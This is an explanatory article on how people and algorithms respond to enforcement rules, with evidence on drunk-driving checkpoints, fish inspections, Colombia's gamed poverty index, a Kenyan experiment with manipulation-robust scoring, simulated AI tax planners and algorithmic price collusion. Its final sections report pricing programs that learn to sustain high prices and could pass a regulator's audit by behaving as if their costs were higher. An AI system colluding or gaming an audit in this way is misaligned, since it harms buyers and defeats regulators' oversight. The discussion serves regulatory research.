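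On a final night of checks, every participating station put its checkpoint on road 2. Compared with control areas, police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers where checkpoints had rotated and 32% fewer where they had been fixed. The second fall was a surprise, since stations with fixed checkpoints had previously checked only road 1. In the model, a driver who meets a checkpoint on road 1 concludes that a crackdown is on and expects checks on road 2 as well. Some drivers try road 3, because they initially put the chance of a checkpoint there during a crackdown at only about 6%. Under the fixed schedule they find no police there and keep using it, but under the rotating schedule they eventually meet a checkpoint there too.

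Duflo and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which every driver hears at once about every checkpoint. It explained about 10% of the variation in the number of drunk drivers caught, compared with 35% for the version in which drivers learn only from their own trips, so drivers in Rajasthan seem to have learned mostly on their own. Drivers who report checkpoints to one another through a phone app would probably learn a fixed pattern much faster.

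### How long and how widely to check

The researchers used the fitted model to find the best way to allocate 20 checkpoints per station. The best plan depends on what drivers believe when the campaign starts. The figures below come from the 2019 version, which allowed the campaign to last up to 90 days.

| Drivers' beliefs | Announced in advance? | Length | Share on road 1 | Fall in drunk driving |
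|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated in Rajasthan | no | 82 days | 35% | 36% |
| As estimated in Rajasthan | yes | 77 days | 20% | 47% |
| Correct on average | no | 21 days | 75% | 90% |
| Correct on average | yes | over 31 days | 35% | 100% |

Drivers who have never experienced a crackdown expect it to be short and to skip road 3. The police have to change both beliefs, which takes a long campaign on all three roads. Drivers who know how crackdowns work only need to find out that one has started, and the police can tell them fastest by putting most of the checkpoints on the busiest road. The police still need some checks on the other two roads, or drivers would know that those roads were unchecked.

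Both versions of the paper advise spreading checks widely when drivers are inexperienced. This advice is more trustworthy than any of the exact figures, because the two versions' estimates differ a great deal. The 2019 version estimates the cost of meeting a checkpoint at about 5,900, and the 2024 version at about 72,000. The 2024 version allows 120 days and recommends a 100-day campaign for drivers with the beliefs found in Rajasthan. For drivers with correct beliefs, it recommends 20 days with 90% of the checks on road 1.

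An announcement works so well in the model because drivers believe it. Duflo and colleagues point out that the police might be tempted to announce crackdowns and never carry them out, just as the inspector in the two-market example was tempted to stay at home once vendors obeyed. Drivers would eventually learn to ignore the announcements, and the police would lose the advantage of leading.

### When the inspector learns too

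In both trials, only the regulated side learned. The researchers set the schedules in advance, and the inspectors and police were meant to follow them whatever they found. The trials therefore show how people respond when a rule-maker commits to a plan, but not how the two sides eventually behave when the rule-maker also adapts.

They do show how an inspector who learned from its own records could go wrong. Sernapesca's inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they inspected, about a third of the rate that the mystery shoppers found. An agency that sent more inspectors wherever they had found hake would move them away from the vendors who hid it best. In Rajasthan, a police chief who saw the catch fall at a fixed checkpoint might have concluded that drunk driving was falling. But night accidents fell significantly only at the stations with rotating checkpoints, where the catch held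 steady. An inspectorate that wants to learn therefore needs a measure that evasion does not distort, such as accident records or mystery shoppers. (In Chile the researchers never told Sernapesca which vendors the shoppers had caught, to protect the vendors' privacy.)

Many real inspectorates adapt by visiting past offenders more often. The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 why this can work even when fines are low. Suppose selling banned fish is worth $10 a day and the fine is $15. To stop the sales by inspecting all vendors equally often, the agency would have to visit each one on at least two days in three. Instead, it splits them into two groups, visiting the lenient group on 10% of days and the strict group on 50%. A vendor caught selling moves to the strict group, where each clean inspection brings a one-in-ten chance of returning to the lenient one.

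In the lenient group, a vendor sells every day and makes $8.50 a day after expected fines. After ten days on average, an inspector catches him and he moves to the strict group. He could keep selling there for $2.50 a day, but he would never return to the lenient group. If he obeys the ban instead, he returns after about 20 days and averages $2.83 a day over the whole cycle. A patient vendor therefore obeys on two days out of three, although the fine alone is too small to deter him in either group. The agency visits him on about 37% of days, and if it spread those visits evenly, he would sell every day.

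Here the regulator benefits from vendors being patient, whereas earlier a firm's patience let it mislead its regulator. A vendor who cared only about the present would sell even in the strict group, because the benefit of obeying comes only later. But the scheme depends on inspectors catching vendors who sell. A vendor who had learned to hide his fish, as many did in Chile, would pass inspections while still selling and soon return to the lenient group.

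Field evidence suggests that targeted inspections can work better than purely random ones. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with a pollution regulator that doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen set of factories. They reported in 2018 that compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had to assign the extra visits at random, and inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on those visits than on the ones the regulator chose itself. Using a model fitted to the experiment, the researchers estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

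This is consistent with the case for random visits. In the two-market example, the best odds were 65 to 35 because the inspector knew which market was more tempting. An inspectorate can use what it knows about each site to set the odds of a visit and still leave the day to chance. The risk is that firms learn which signs attract inspectors and remove those signs without reducing the pollution.

The people who enforce a rule can also adapt in ways that weaken it. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a scheme in India that punished nurses for missing work. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and after 18 months it had no effect. A one-month trial, like the one in Chile, would have missed this.

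## Can a published rule be made to withstand gaming?

A rule-maker that publishes a scoring formula can't rely on surprise as an inspector can. Anyone who knows which answers or habits raise the score can change their own to match. The rule-maker can hide the formula or look for one that still predicts well after people have adapted to it. Colombia's government made the formula for its poverty index secret after local officials gamed it. In Kenya, researchers ran a field experiment on published rules they had designed to withstand gaming.

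### Colombia's poverty index

Starting in 1994, Colombia gave poor families a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100, based on their answers to questions about housing, utilities, education, income and household members. An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. Local officials interviewed the families and entered the answers into a program that the central government supplied. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to these officials in a presentation and a pamphlet.

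Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that the number of families began to drop sharply just above a score of 47 in 1998, and that the drop grew until 2003. They also applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had anything to gain from a low score, and found no drop at 47.

Camacho and Conover's 2010 draft reports that most recorded scores matched the recorded answers, so the cheats had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below 47, compared with about half the people in the 1993 survey. The researchers estimate that about three million of the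 country's 40 million people had false scores.

In the six months before mayoral elections, the drop at 47 was larger where the races were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were trading eligibility for votes. Releasing the formula made it easier to aim just below 47, but may not fully explain the drop. In the same years, voters were learning that an interview alone did not bring benefits, which gave politicians a new reason to lower scores.

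A better choice of weights would not have stopped these officials, because whoever types in the answers can change any of them with almost no effort. A rule can withstand gaming only if some of the things it measures are hard to fake.

### Measuring what it costs to fake a habit

Many Kenyans borrow small sums from lenders that score them on how they use their phones. One fraudster reportedly studied such a lender's decisions for several months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an experiment with an app that imitated these lenders, run in 2019 and early 2020 with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid people according to its predictions about them, such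 as whether they had a high income.

Each week, participants received one of three kinds of challenge:

- A control challenge paid a flat sum, whatever people did.
- A simple challenge rewarded one behaviour, for example with 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
- A complex challenge offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that the participant was, say, a high earner.

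The researchers chose the behaviours and rates in the simple challenges at random, so they could measure how strongly people responded to each reward. They assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, as in the score example. A person who earns w cents per action then adds

g × w/c

actions a week, where c measures how expensive the behaviour is to change and g is the person's ability to game. For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text would bring about 29 extra texts from someone with g = 1. For calls made, c was 0.48, and a cent per call would bring about two extra calls. For the average length of evening calls, c was nearly 20,000. People also differed. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

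### How the robust rule uses these costs

The naive rule in the experiment used the weights that best predicted each characteristic from people's ordinary phone use. The robust rule used the weights that would predict best after everyone had responded to them, as a Stackelberg leader would. Choosing these weights is hard because g differs from person to person. If everyone had the same g, the constant term could cancel the gaming.

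Adding a second score to the score example shows what the robust rule does. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two unrelated traits, and a separate score measures each one. The first score is easy to game (λ = 0.25) and the second is hard (λ = 4). People's gaming ability has variance 1, and the constant removes the average inflation. The loss is then

½[(1 − θ₁)² + (1 − θ₂)² + (θ₁²/0.25 + θ₂²/4)²].

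| Rule | Weight on easy score | Weight on hard score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1 | 9.03 |
| Ignore both scores | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Drop the easy score | 0 | 0.907 | 0.525 |
| Robust | 0.238 | 0.833 | 0.384 |

The robust rule keeps a little weight on the easily gamed score, because people hardly bother to game it at a low weight and it still carries information.

The Kenyan rules for guessing income differed in a similar way. The table gives the payment in cents for each action.

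| Behaviour | Cost c | Naive rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

High earners sent fewer texts and made more calls, so both rules penalised texts and rewarded calls. The robust rule's weight on texts sent was almost three quarters smaller than the naive rule's, but its weight on calls was only 13% smaller. Given the estimated costs, someone with g = 1 would send about 11 fewer texts a week under the naive rule, and about three fewer because of the robust rule's weight on texts sent.

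### Secret and published rules

In the complex challenges, the researchers chose at random which rule each participant faced and whether they could see it. Under a secret rule, people saw only what the app was trying to guess and what they could earn. Under a published rule, they also saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would pay. The table shows the typical difference, in dollars, between what the app paid and what it would have paid had it known the truth, across all the characteristics it tried to guess.

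| | Naive rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if nobody games | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Predicted, if published | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Measured, secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Measured, published | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When both rules were published, the robust rule's error was 11% smaller than the naive rule's, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Publishing the naive rule raised its error by 23%. Publishing the robust rule instead would give an error 9.3% above that of the secret naive rule, eliminating about 59% of that increase. The robust rule's own error was about 11% higher when published than when secret.

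These are averages over several characteristics. For income alone, the published robust rule had an error of $3.48 against $3.68 for the naive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's August 2026 appendix, the researchers preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare, so the gain from switching would probably be smaller for a typical rule. Some participants had already practised the rewarded behaviours in simple challenges, but excluding these participants gave almost the same errors for the published rules, 4.68 and 4.11.

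Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income and in intelligence, so the app could not have predicted either well even if everyone had behaved honestly. The experiment is good evidence that people game a formula as soon as they see it and that a robust rule limits the damage. Because each challenge lasted less than a week, it doesn't show what people would do after living with the same rule for a year.

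### How well must the rule-maker know the costs?

Björkegren and colleagues' model overestimated how much people would game the published naive rule, predicting an error of 7.78 when the actual error was 4.64. Its prediction for the robust rule was much closer. They conclude that the method may not need precise estimates of how hard gaming is, because it seems to work by avoiding rules that are easy to game.

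Two simpler methods support this view. In the first, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. The guessed costs had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations, using the guessed costs still produced about 80% of the improvement from using the measured costs for the income rule, but none of it for the intelligence rule. In the second, the naive procedure could choose only from the half of the behaviours that were hardest to fake. Its predicted error for income was $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for the unrestricted naive rule. For intelligence, it did slightly worse than the unrestricted naive rule. All these figures come from the model that exaggerated gaming of the naive rule, so they are better for ranking the methods than for measuring the gains.

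A rule-maker that can tolerate some bad rounds may not need to measure costs. In another of the researchers' simulations, the naive rule had a squared error of about 4,200 once people responded, and refitting it to only the latest data made it switch back and forth between two kinds of rule. Refitting it to all the data so far brought the error down to 7.2, close to the robust rule's 6.9. Predicting the same value for everyone would have given an error of about 10.

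Costs also change. A cheaper text bundle, or an app that sends texts automatically, would make the Kenyan estimates for texts obsolete. The assumption that each extra action costs more than the last can fail too. One survey worker pointed out that if a call costs 4 cents a minute and the app pays 2 cents a second, people will leave the line open all day. Björkegren and colleagues suggest calculating some costs from market prices, so that when the price of a call changes, the rule-maker could update them without repeating the experiment.

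The rule-maker must also avoid refitting a robust rule, because refitting would move it away from the optimal weights, as it did in the score example. A government agency could leave the rule alone. Lenders in a competitive market probably could not, because a rival that refitted its own rule would predict better until applicants reacted. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* treats credit scores as a case where the market settles on the stable rule and a better one would require government policy or collusion.

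### Who bears the burden?

A robust rule can help or hurt honest people, depending on the kind of rule. When a rule gives a number, making it robust usually means lowering the weights that people can exploit, so they waste less effort. In the score example with λ = 1, each person spends 0.50 on gaming under the naive weight of 1 and 0.17 under the optimal weight.

Making a rule with a cutoff robust to gaming means raising the cutoff, and qualified people then have to game it too. Milli and colleagues use "social burden" to mean the amount qualified people must spend to pass, and they prove that a decision-maker can gain accuracy against gaming only by increasing this burden. The increase is larger for people whose gaming costs are higher. In the lending example with a cutoff of 675, a qualified applicant with a true score of 640 spends 0.35 to pass if each point costs 0.01 to fake, and 0.70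 if each costs 0.02. If the lender raises the cutoff to 690, these amounts rise to 0.50 and 1.00.

Paying for advice for the second group may not solve this. Suppose a subsidy lowers that group's cost to 0.01 a point as well. The lender can then raise the bar to 700 and make no mistakes. If true scores are evenly spread, the subsidised group gains nothing overall, because its members with scores below 650 gain exactly as much as those above 650 lose. The other group is worse off than before, so only the lender benefits overall. Hu and colleagues prove that in some cases a subsidy leaves both groups worse off.

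A robust rule can also treat skill at gaming as evidence that someone is the kind of person the rule-maker wants. The Kenya paper's appendix simulates a population in which such people find gaming easier than others do. Gaming then improves prediction. It lowers the naive rule's squared error from 24.6 to 20.5, and the robust rule, which uses this pattern, has an error of 10.4. A lender might find the same pattern if richer borrowers were more likely to repay and better able to afford advice. Its rule would then be more accurate on average, but reliable borrowers who could not afford advice would look less reliable than they are.

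### Keeping the rule secret

Over a single week in Kenya, secrecy protected accuracy better than robust design did. The secret naive rule had an error of 3.78, compared with 4.13 for the published robust rule. People who could not see the rule mostly guessed wrong about what it rewarded. Across all the complex challenges, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the rewarded direction, while about 75% were under published rules. Uncertainty may also discourage gaming directly, because cautious people will put little into a change that might not be rewarded.

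Secrecy protects a rule only until somebody works out the formula, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did, and the rule-maker then finds out from its losses. Secrecy also didn't stop insiders in Colombia, where the government had given the formula to the officials who ran the interviews.

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire in 2003 and kept the new formula secret. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that found people still manipulated the index. Lopez (2020), in *Experimenting with Poverty*, reports that the planning department refused to explain how the fourth version predicts people's income, saying that disclosure could lead to fraud. By then, 18 national programmes used the score. A family that lost a benefit could not check whether the formula had scored it correctly, and Lopez calls the system a black box. European data protection law, by contrast,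 gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

The planning department also intended to check people's answers against at least 34 databases, including tax, pension and property records. An earlier check against pension and health records had flagged about 653,000 cases for verification because the people appeared to have high incomes or to be dead. Such checks make lying harder to get away with, whether or not the formula is secret. But they also expose far more of poor people's personal data to the state, which is one of Lopez's main objections. An error in any of the databases could also cause someone to lose a benefit.

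Raising the bar to offset faking works badly when the bar is secret. A lender that sets its bar at 650 to allow for 50 points of faking is relying on qualified applicants to fake as well. An applicant with a true score of 620 is qualified, but if she doesn't know about the bar, she will report 620 and the lender will reject her.

### People who don't calculate

The same thing happens if people know the bar but don't respond to it as the theory assumes. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the perfectly rational applicant with one who has three biases from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. This applicant feels a loss more than a gain of the same size, judges a result against expectations that differ from person to person, and overrates small chances.

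In the lending example, rational applicants fake up to 50 points, and the right bar is 650. If the cost of faking feels twice as large as it is, applicants fake at most 25 points. The right bar is then 625, and a bar of 650 rejects qualified people with true scores between 600 and 625. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. If applicants were counting on the loan and dread a refusal, they may act as though passing were worth 1.5 instead of 1 and fake up to 75 points. The right bar is then 675, and a bar of 650 accepts unqualified people with true scores from 575, which is under-defence.

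Lv and colleagues also describe under-defence as people overshooting the point where a rational applicant would stop. With a single pass mark, overshooting alone makes no difference, since 650 and 700 both pass. The harm comes from unqualified people who would not have tried to pass if they had calculated correctly.

Their remedy is to train the classifier against simulated applicants who have all three biases. In the lending example, this lowers the bar where the biases discourage faking and raises it where they encourage faking. People with different expectations act as though their costs differed, so no single bar is right for everyone. Lv and colleagues prove that a classifier trained for rational applicants loses accuracy if enough people depart far enough from rational behaviour. Finding out how many real applicants do so would require field data.

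The Kenyan method partly avoids the problem, because it estimates costs from what people actually did. If a chore feels twice as unpleasant as it is, the estimated cost is already twice as high. The biases would cause errors only if they differed between the experiment and real use, as they might when a large loan is at stake instead of a few dollars. The Kenyan data also give a reason not to assume a bias without measuring it. Loss aversion should make people respond more strongly to deductions than to rewards, but participants seemed to respond less. However, there were few data on deductions, and people who already sent few texts could not cut many.

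### Rewarding real improvement

Making more phone calls does not raise anyone's income, so every response in the Kenyan experiment was gaming. Where people can also improve what the rule-maker cares about, the rule-maker can try to write a rule that encourages that instead. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled this problem in 2019, using students as an example.

Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's test mark and homework mark by 1 point each. An hour spent preparing to cheat raises only the test mark, by 1.5, and an hour of copying raises only the homework mark, by 1.5. If the teacher counts only the test, the student does best by cheating. If both marks count equally, studying earns 2 points an hour and either shortcut earns 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as neither mark counts more than twice as much as the other. The teacher can therefore get the student to study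 by counting both marks, even though each is easy to game.

Now suppose each shortcut raises its mark by 2.5 points an hour. A student who splits an hour between cheating and copying gains 1.25 points on each mark, which is more than studying gives on either, so no weighting can make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, no rule that rewards higher marks will lead to studying if some mix of shortcuts produces better marks for the same effort. The teacher then has to make cheating harder or find another measure. If no such mix exists, a simple weighted sum is enough.

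A rule-maker can also use only features that cause the outcome. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, the 2023 version of the Kenya paper, notes that people who change these features to game the rule can then improve the outcome itself, but that predictions can become less accurate because the rule discards useful proxies. In a poverty index, causal features can also discourage families from becoming better off. Colombia's index gave better-off families higher scores, so a family just below the cutoff of 47 could lose its health insurance if it improved its house or earned more. A government that wants to help such families without discouraging them may do better with features they can't easily change.

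Choosing causal features requires knowing what causes what. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed in 2020 that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out causes from data. A lender may see that people with savings repay more often, but it can't tell from its records whether saving makes people more reliable or reliable people are more likely to save. To find out, it could reward randomly chosen borrowers for saving, much as the Kenyan app rewarded calls, but it would have to wait until the loans fell due to see whether those borrowers repaid more often than the others.

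## What happens when both sides are learning programs?

Searching for the best rule is expensive when the rule-maker has to test each candidate on real people and wait for them to respond. Some researchers therefore simulate the people with learning programs and use another program to search for the rule. Outside simulations, learning programs are already subject to real rules. Many online sellers use such programs to set their prices, and competition authorities have to work out whether the programs are competing.

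### A simulated tax office

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small grid world in which four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. More skilled workers earn more coins per house. A worker's reward falls with its labour and rises with its coins, though each extra coin adds less. At the start of each tax year, a planner that can't see the workers' skill levels sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. It then shares the revenue equally among the workers.

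The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by trial and error, in two nested loops. In the inner loop, each worker learns to maximise its own reward under the taxes it faces. In the outer loop, the planner learns which taxes maximise social welfare. The researchers measure welfare either as equality times productivity or as an average of the workers' rewards that gives more weight to the poor.

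Training the planner and the workers at the same time is unstable. Each tax change alters which behaviour is rewarded, and while the workers are still acting almost at random, the planner can't distinguish a bad tax from an unskilled response to a good one. Workers who build badly also work and pay tax for little income, which may discourage them from learning at all. In a later version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) describe steadying the training in stages.

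1. The workers start with low labour costs and no taxes, and the labour costs rise gradually.
2. Taxes then come in gradually, at nearly random rates. Each worker's network takes the current rates as an input, so the workers learn to respond to many different tax schedules.
3. The planner begins to learn. A bonus for varied behaviour keeps both sides exploring, so that they adapt to each other gradually.

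The second stage helps make the planner a leader. By the time it starts to learn, the workers already respond sensibly to whatever rates they see, so the planner can observe the response to a new schedule within a single run. An earlier section described rule-makers that got the same advantage by updating slowly.

### What the planner gained

The researchers compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which derives tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly those incomes respond to taxes (their elasticity). In an economy where each worker makes only one decision, the formula is optimal, and the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the grid world, the planner did better than the formula. In the 2020 version, the gain was 16% in equality times productivity. In the 2021 version, the gain with four workers was over 12% on that measure and over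 8% on weighted welfare. With ten workers, the gains fell to 8.6% and 2%.

The formula did worse mainly because it assumes that one worker's response to a tax doesn't affect the others. In the grid world, a higher rate on the second-highest bracket leads the most skilled worker to buy less wood and stone. The prices of both fall, and the low-skilled workers who sell them earn less, although they never reach that bracket. A standard regression on the simulated tax records put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. The 2021 comparison used the formula's best value, so a poor estimate doesn't explain the planner's lead there.

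Simulated high earners also learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins a year and 20% on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. High earners did this under both Saez's formula and the planner's taxes, which charge lower rates on some high incomes. They did not do it under a copy of the US federal schedule, where rates only rise with income and bunching it would increase their tax.

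The planner's measured gains already account for this avoidance, because the workers were doing it in the runs where the gains were measured. But real taxpayers have many more options, such as hiding income or moving abroad. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of tax systems depends on the absence of such responses and on the chosen measure of welfare.

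### Trying the taxes on people

For the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues also had people play the workers. They recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them about $20 an hour, partly based on results. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems. Measured by equality times productivity, a tax schedule learned in the simulation did about as well as Saez's formula and was significantly better only than the system with no taxes. In a second batch of games, it did significantly better than all three alternatives on weighted welfare.

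These trials tested a much simpler economy. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't find a trading screen that people could use, although trading explains much of the planner's advantage in the simulation. They divided the income cut-offs by three because people produced less than the programs. They also dropped 14 of the 125 games for very low total output. Connection problems apparently often caused the low output, but output was part of what the researchers were measuring. Participants sometimes blocked each other's access to resources, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

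The planner had also stopped learning before people started to play, so the trials show how people responded to a fixed schedule over a few games, but not how people and a learning planner would adapt to each other. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), describes its work as a proof of concept and does not endorse its learned policies for actual use.

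### Later simulated economies

*ADAGE* (Evans, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) turns the two loops into a general framework, with the outer layer as a Stackelberg leader and the simulated agents as followers. The two layers take turns improving, each while the other's strategy stays fixed, but the researchers don't prove that this process converges. In a tax simulation with households, firms and banks, the learned taxes produced higher welfare than a free market, which is a much easier benchmark to beat than Saez's formula.

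Evans and colleagues also used data from an earlier market experiment in which people's prices fluctuated more than those of perfectly rational traders would. The outer layer adjusted how rational the simulated traders were, and it reproduced the overall distribution of prices better than the alternatives. This is a step towards realistic agents, but the researchers fitted the simulation to these data, so the match is not evidence that the agents would respond to a new rule as people would.

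Other researchers now use language models as the workers, the planner or both. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a planner taxes up to 100 simulated workers with different personas, and its taxes come close to those of Saez's formula. The simulation also reproduces political patterns, such as a majority exploiting a minority. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner made its simulated economy more equal without much loss of productivity.

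The training data for language models probably contains a good deal about taxes, including the theory researchers use to judge the simulations. When a simulation agrees with the theory, the models may partly be repeating that data. A better test would be to simulate a real tax change that is not in the training data and compare the results with what people did.

### How pricing programs reach high prices

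When two sellers use learning programs, each program's prices affect what the other learns. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses a simple market to show why this worries regulators. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1, then buys the better deal, or neither if both are priced above those values.

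| | Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Buyers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.159 | 0.114 | 72.5% |
| Both higher | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.169 | 0.122 | 61% |
| Seller 1 undercuts | 0.50 and 0.65 | 0.176 | 0.106 | 67.5% |

At the competitive prices, neither seller gains by changing its price alone. Both earn more at the higher prices, but either could then gain by undercutting the other, so the higher prices will last only if something prevents this.

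Emilio Calvano and co-authors showed in 2020 that programs can learn on their own to prevent undercutting. Their simulated sellers used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each action in each situation and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Here, the situation consisted of the last round's prices. The programs learned to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices and then slowly raising them again, so a seller that undercuts its rival gains briefly but then loses more in the price war that follows. Nobody programmed this threat, and Hartline notes that a regulator who read the source code would find no intention to collude.

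Programs can also reach high prices by mistake. A Q-learning program with no memory of past prices can't punish a rival. But it treats each price as having a fixed average profit, even though that profit depends on the rival's current price. Hartline describes work by Asker and co-authors in which memoryless programs reached competitive prices if they received the profit that every price would have earned, but higher prices if they received only the profit from the price they had posted.

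It is less clear how often this happens in real markets. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose substantially after both firms in a local duopoly switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. They also cite den Boer and co-authors, who re-examined Calvano's program and found too little evidence that such programs systematically learn to collude. In most simulations, the sellers change their prices at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when they change prices at different times, the outcome depends strongly on what information the programs use to set them.

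US courts generally require evidence that firms agreed to keep prices high. Two programs that separately learn to charge high prices have made no agreement, so existing law may not apply to them.

### Testing a seller's records

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose to judge sellers by their data. A seller that comes close to its best response, given the market and its rivals' prices, is competing, whatever those rivals do. The regulator can therefore require every seller's program to have low swap regret. It needs three things from each round:

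- the price that the program posted
- how much it sold at that price
- the probability with which it could have posted each other price.

The regulator also needs a plausible range for the seller's unit cost, but not the source code or the rivals' prices. The probabilities let it estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices. For instance, if a program posts a price of 0.50 in one round out of twenty, each sale at that price counts as twenty.

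The original test required the program to post every possible price now and then. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. For a price the program never posts, the regulator assumes the highest sales consistent with the data. A seller with gaps in its records therefore has to show that its regret would be low even in the worst case. The test then has four steps.

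1. Estimate the sales at every price in every round.
2. Use these estimates to calculate the seller's average swap regret per round, treating each price as a separate action.
3. Repeat the calculation for every plausible cost, and keep the lowest regret.
4. Add a margin for statistical error, and pass the seller if the total is below a threshold.

Ordinary regret would not be enough to detect a seller that holds back from competing. Hartline, Long and Zhang give an example in which seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same as seller 2. This earns it about 0.178 a round, slightly more than any single price would, so it has no ordinary regret. But if it had charged 0.60 every time it charged 0.66, it would have earned about 0.191. The difference is swap regret, which shows that seller 1 is holding back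 from competing for the buyers who would pay more.

The 2025 version adds an example without private information. One seller manipulates a mean-based learner, which chooses prices by their total past profits, so that both charge more than the competitive price in a large share of rounds. Neither seller has ordinary regret in the long run, so both would pass a test based on it. This can't happen if every seller has low swap regret, because play then approaches an equilibrium of the one-round pricing game.

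All the sellers have to pass, however. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can come close to the monopoly level when only one seller has low swap regret. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and every buyer will pay up to 1 and chooses the cheaper seller. One seller posts 1 in half the rounds and 0.49 in the other half, whatever its rival does. The rival is a learning program that could sell in every round at 0.48, or in half the rounds at 0.99. The second earns slightly more, so the rival learns to charge 0.99. Buyers then pay about 0.74 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero.

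Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include cases without threats. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, replies that collusion takes at least two parties, and that only the first seller fails to compete here. That seller has high swap regret because it could sell in many more rounds by charging 0.98 instead of 1, so the test would catch it. But Hartline concedes that a regulator may struggle to tell a manipulator from a seller who has never thought about its prices, so the rule has to cover both.

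The test needs a great deal of data. With ten price levels up to 1, a program that posts each at least 5% of the time, and a target regret of 0.01, the 2025 formula guarantees 95% reliability only after about 7 billion rounds. Even a seller with no regret can't pass in fewer than about 1.8 billion rounds, because of the margin for error. A target of 0.01 would also be too loose for the market in the table, where seller 1 gives up only about 0.006 a round by not undercutting. Hartline, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that their bound is large and that the method suits busy online markets best.

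*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a test for a regulator that can query the programs directly. The regulator freezes the programs, works out how they would respond to any set of previous prices, and looks for patterns typical of reward and punishment. In simulations with Q-learning, two such patterns were strongly correlated with profits above the competitive level. The test is designed to find threats of punishment, so it may be less useful against programs that reach high prices by mistake.

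### Passing the test with high prices

The simplest way for a seller to pass Hartline and colleagues' test is to behave as if its costs were higher. When its rival charges 0.65, a price of 0.60 is not seller 1's best response if its unit cost is 0.10, but it would be if that cost were 0.30.

The 2025 paper shows that a program can end up there without anyone lying about costs. In 100 experiments of a million rounds each, memoryless Q-learning sellers in this market usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, it would fail if the regulator knew its true cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.30 plausible.

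A seller could also ignore information that would lead it to charge less. The test can't detect this, because it can only check whether a seller makes good use of information that shows in its prices.

Hartline, Long and Zhang reply that human sellers can already do both of these things, and that courts don't try to work out what they are thinking. The researchers aim to reduce the new problem of colluding programs to this old one. The 2025 paper adds that regulators can investigate which costs are reasonable in a particular market and narrow the range. Companies that supply pricing software could also be required to record the costs their clients enter. These remedies should work better for a shop that resells goods at known wholesale prices than for a hotel or an airline, where the cost of one more customer is hard to determine.

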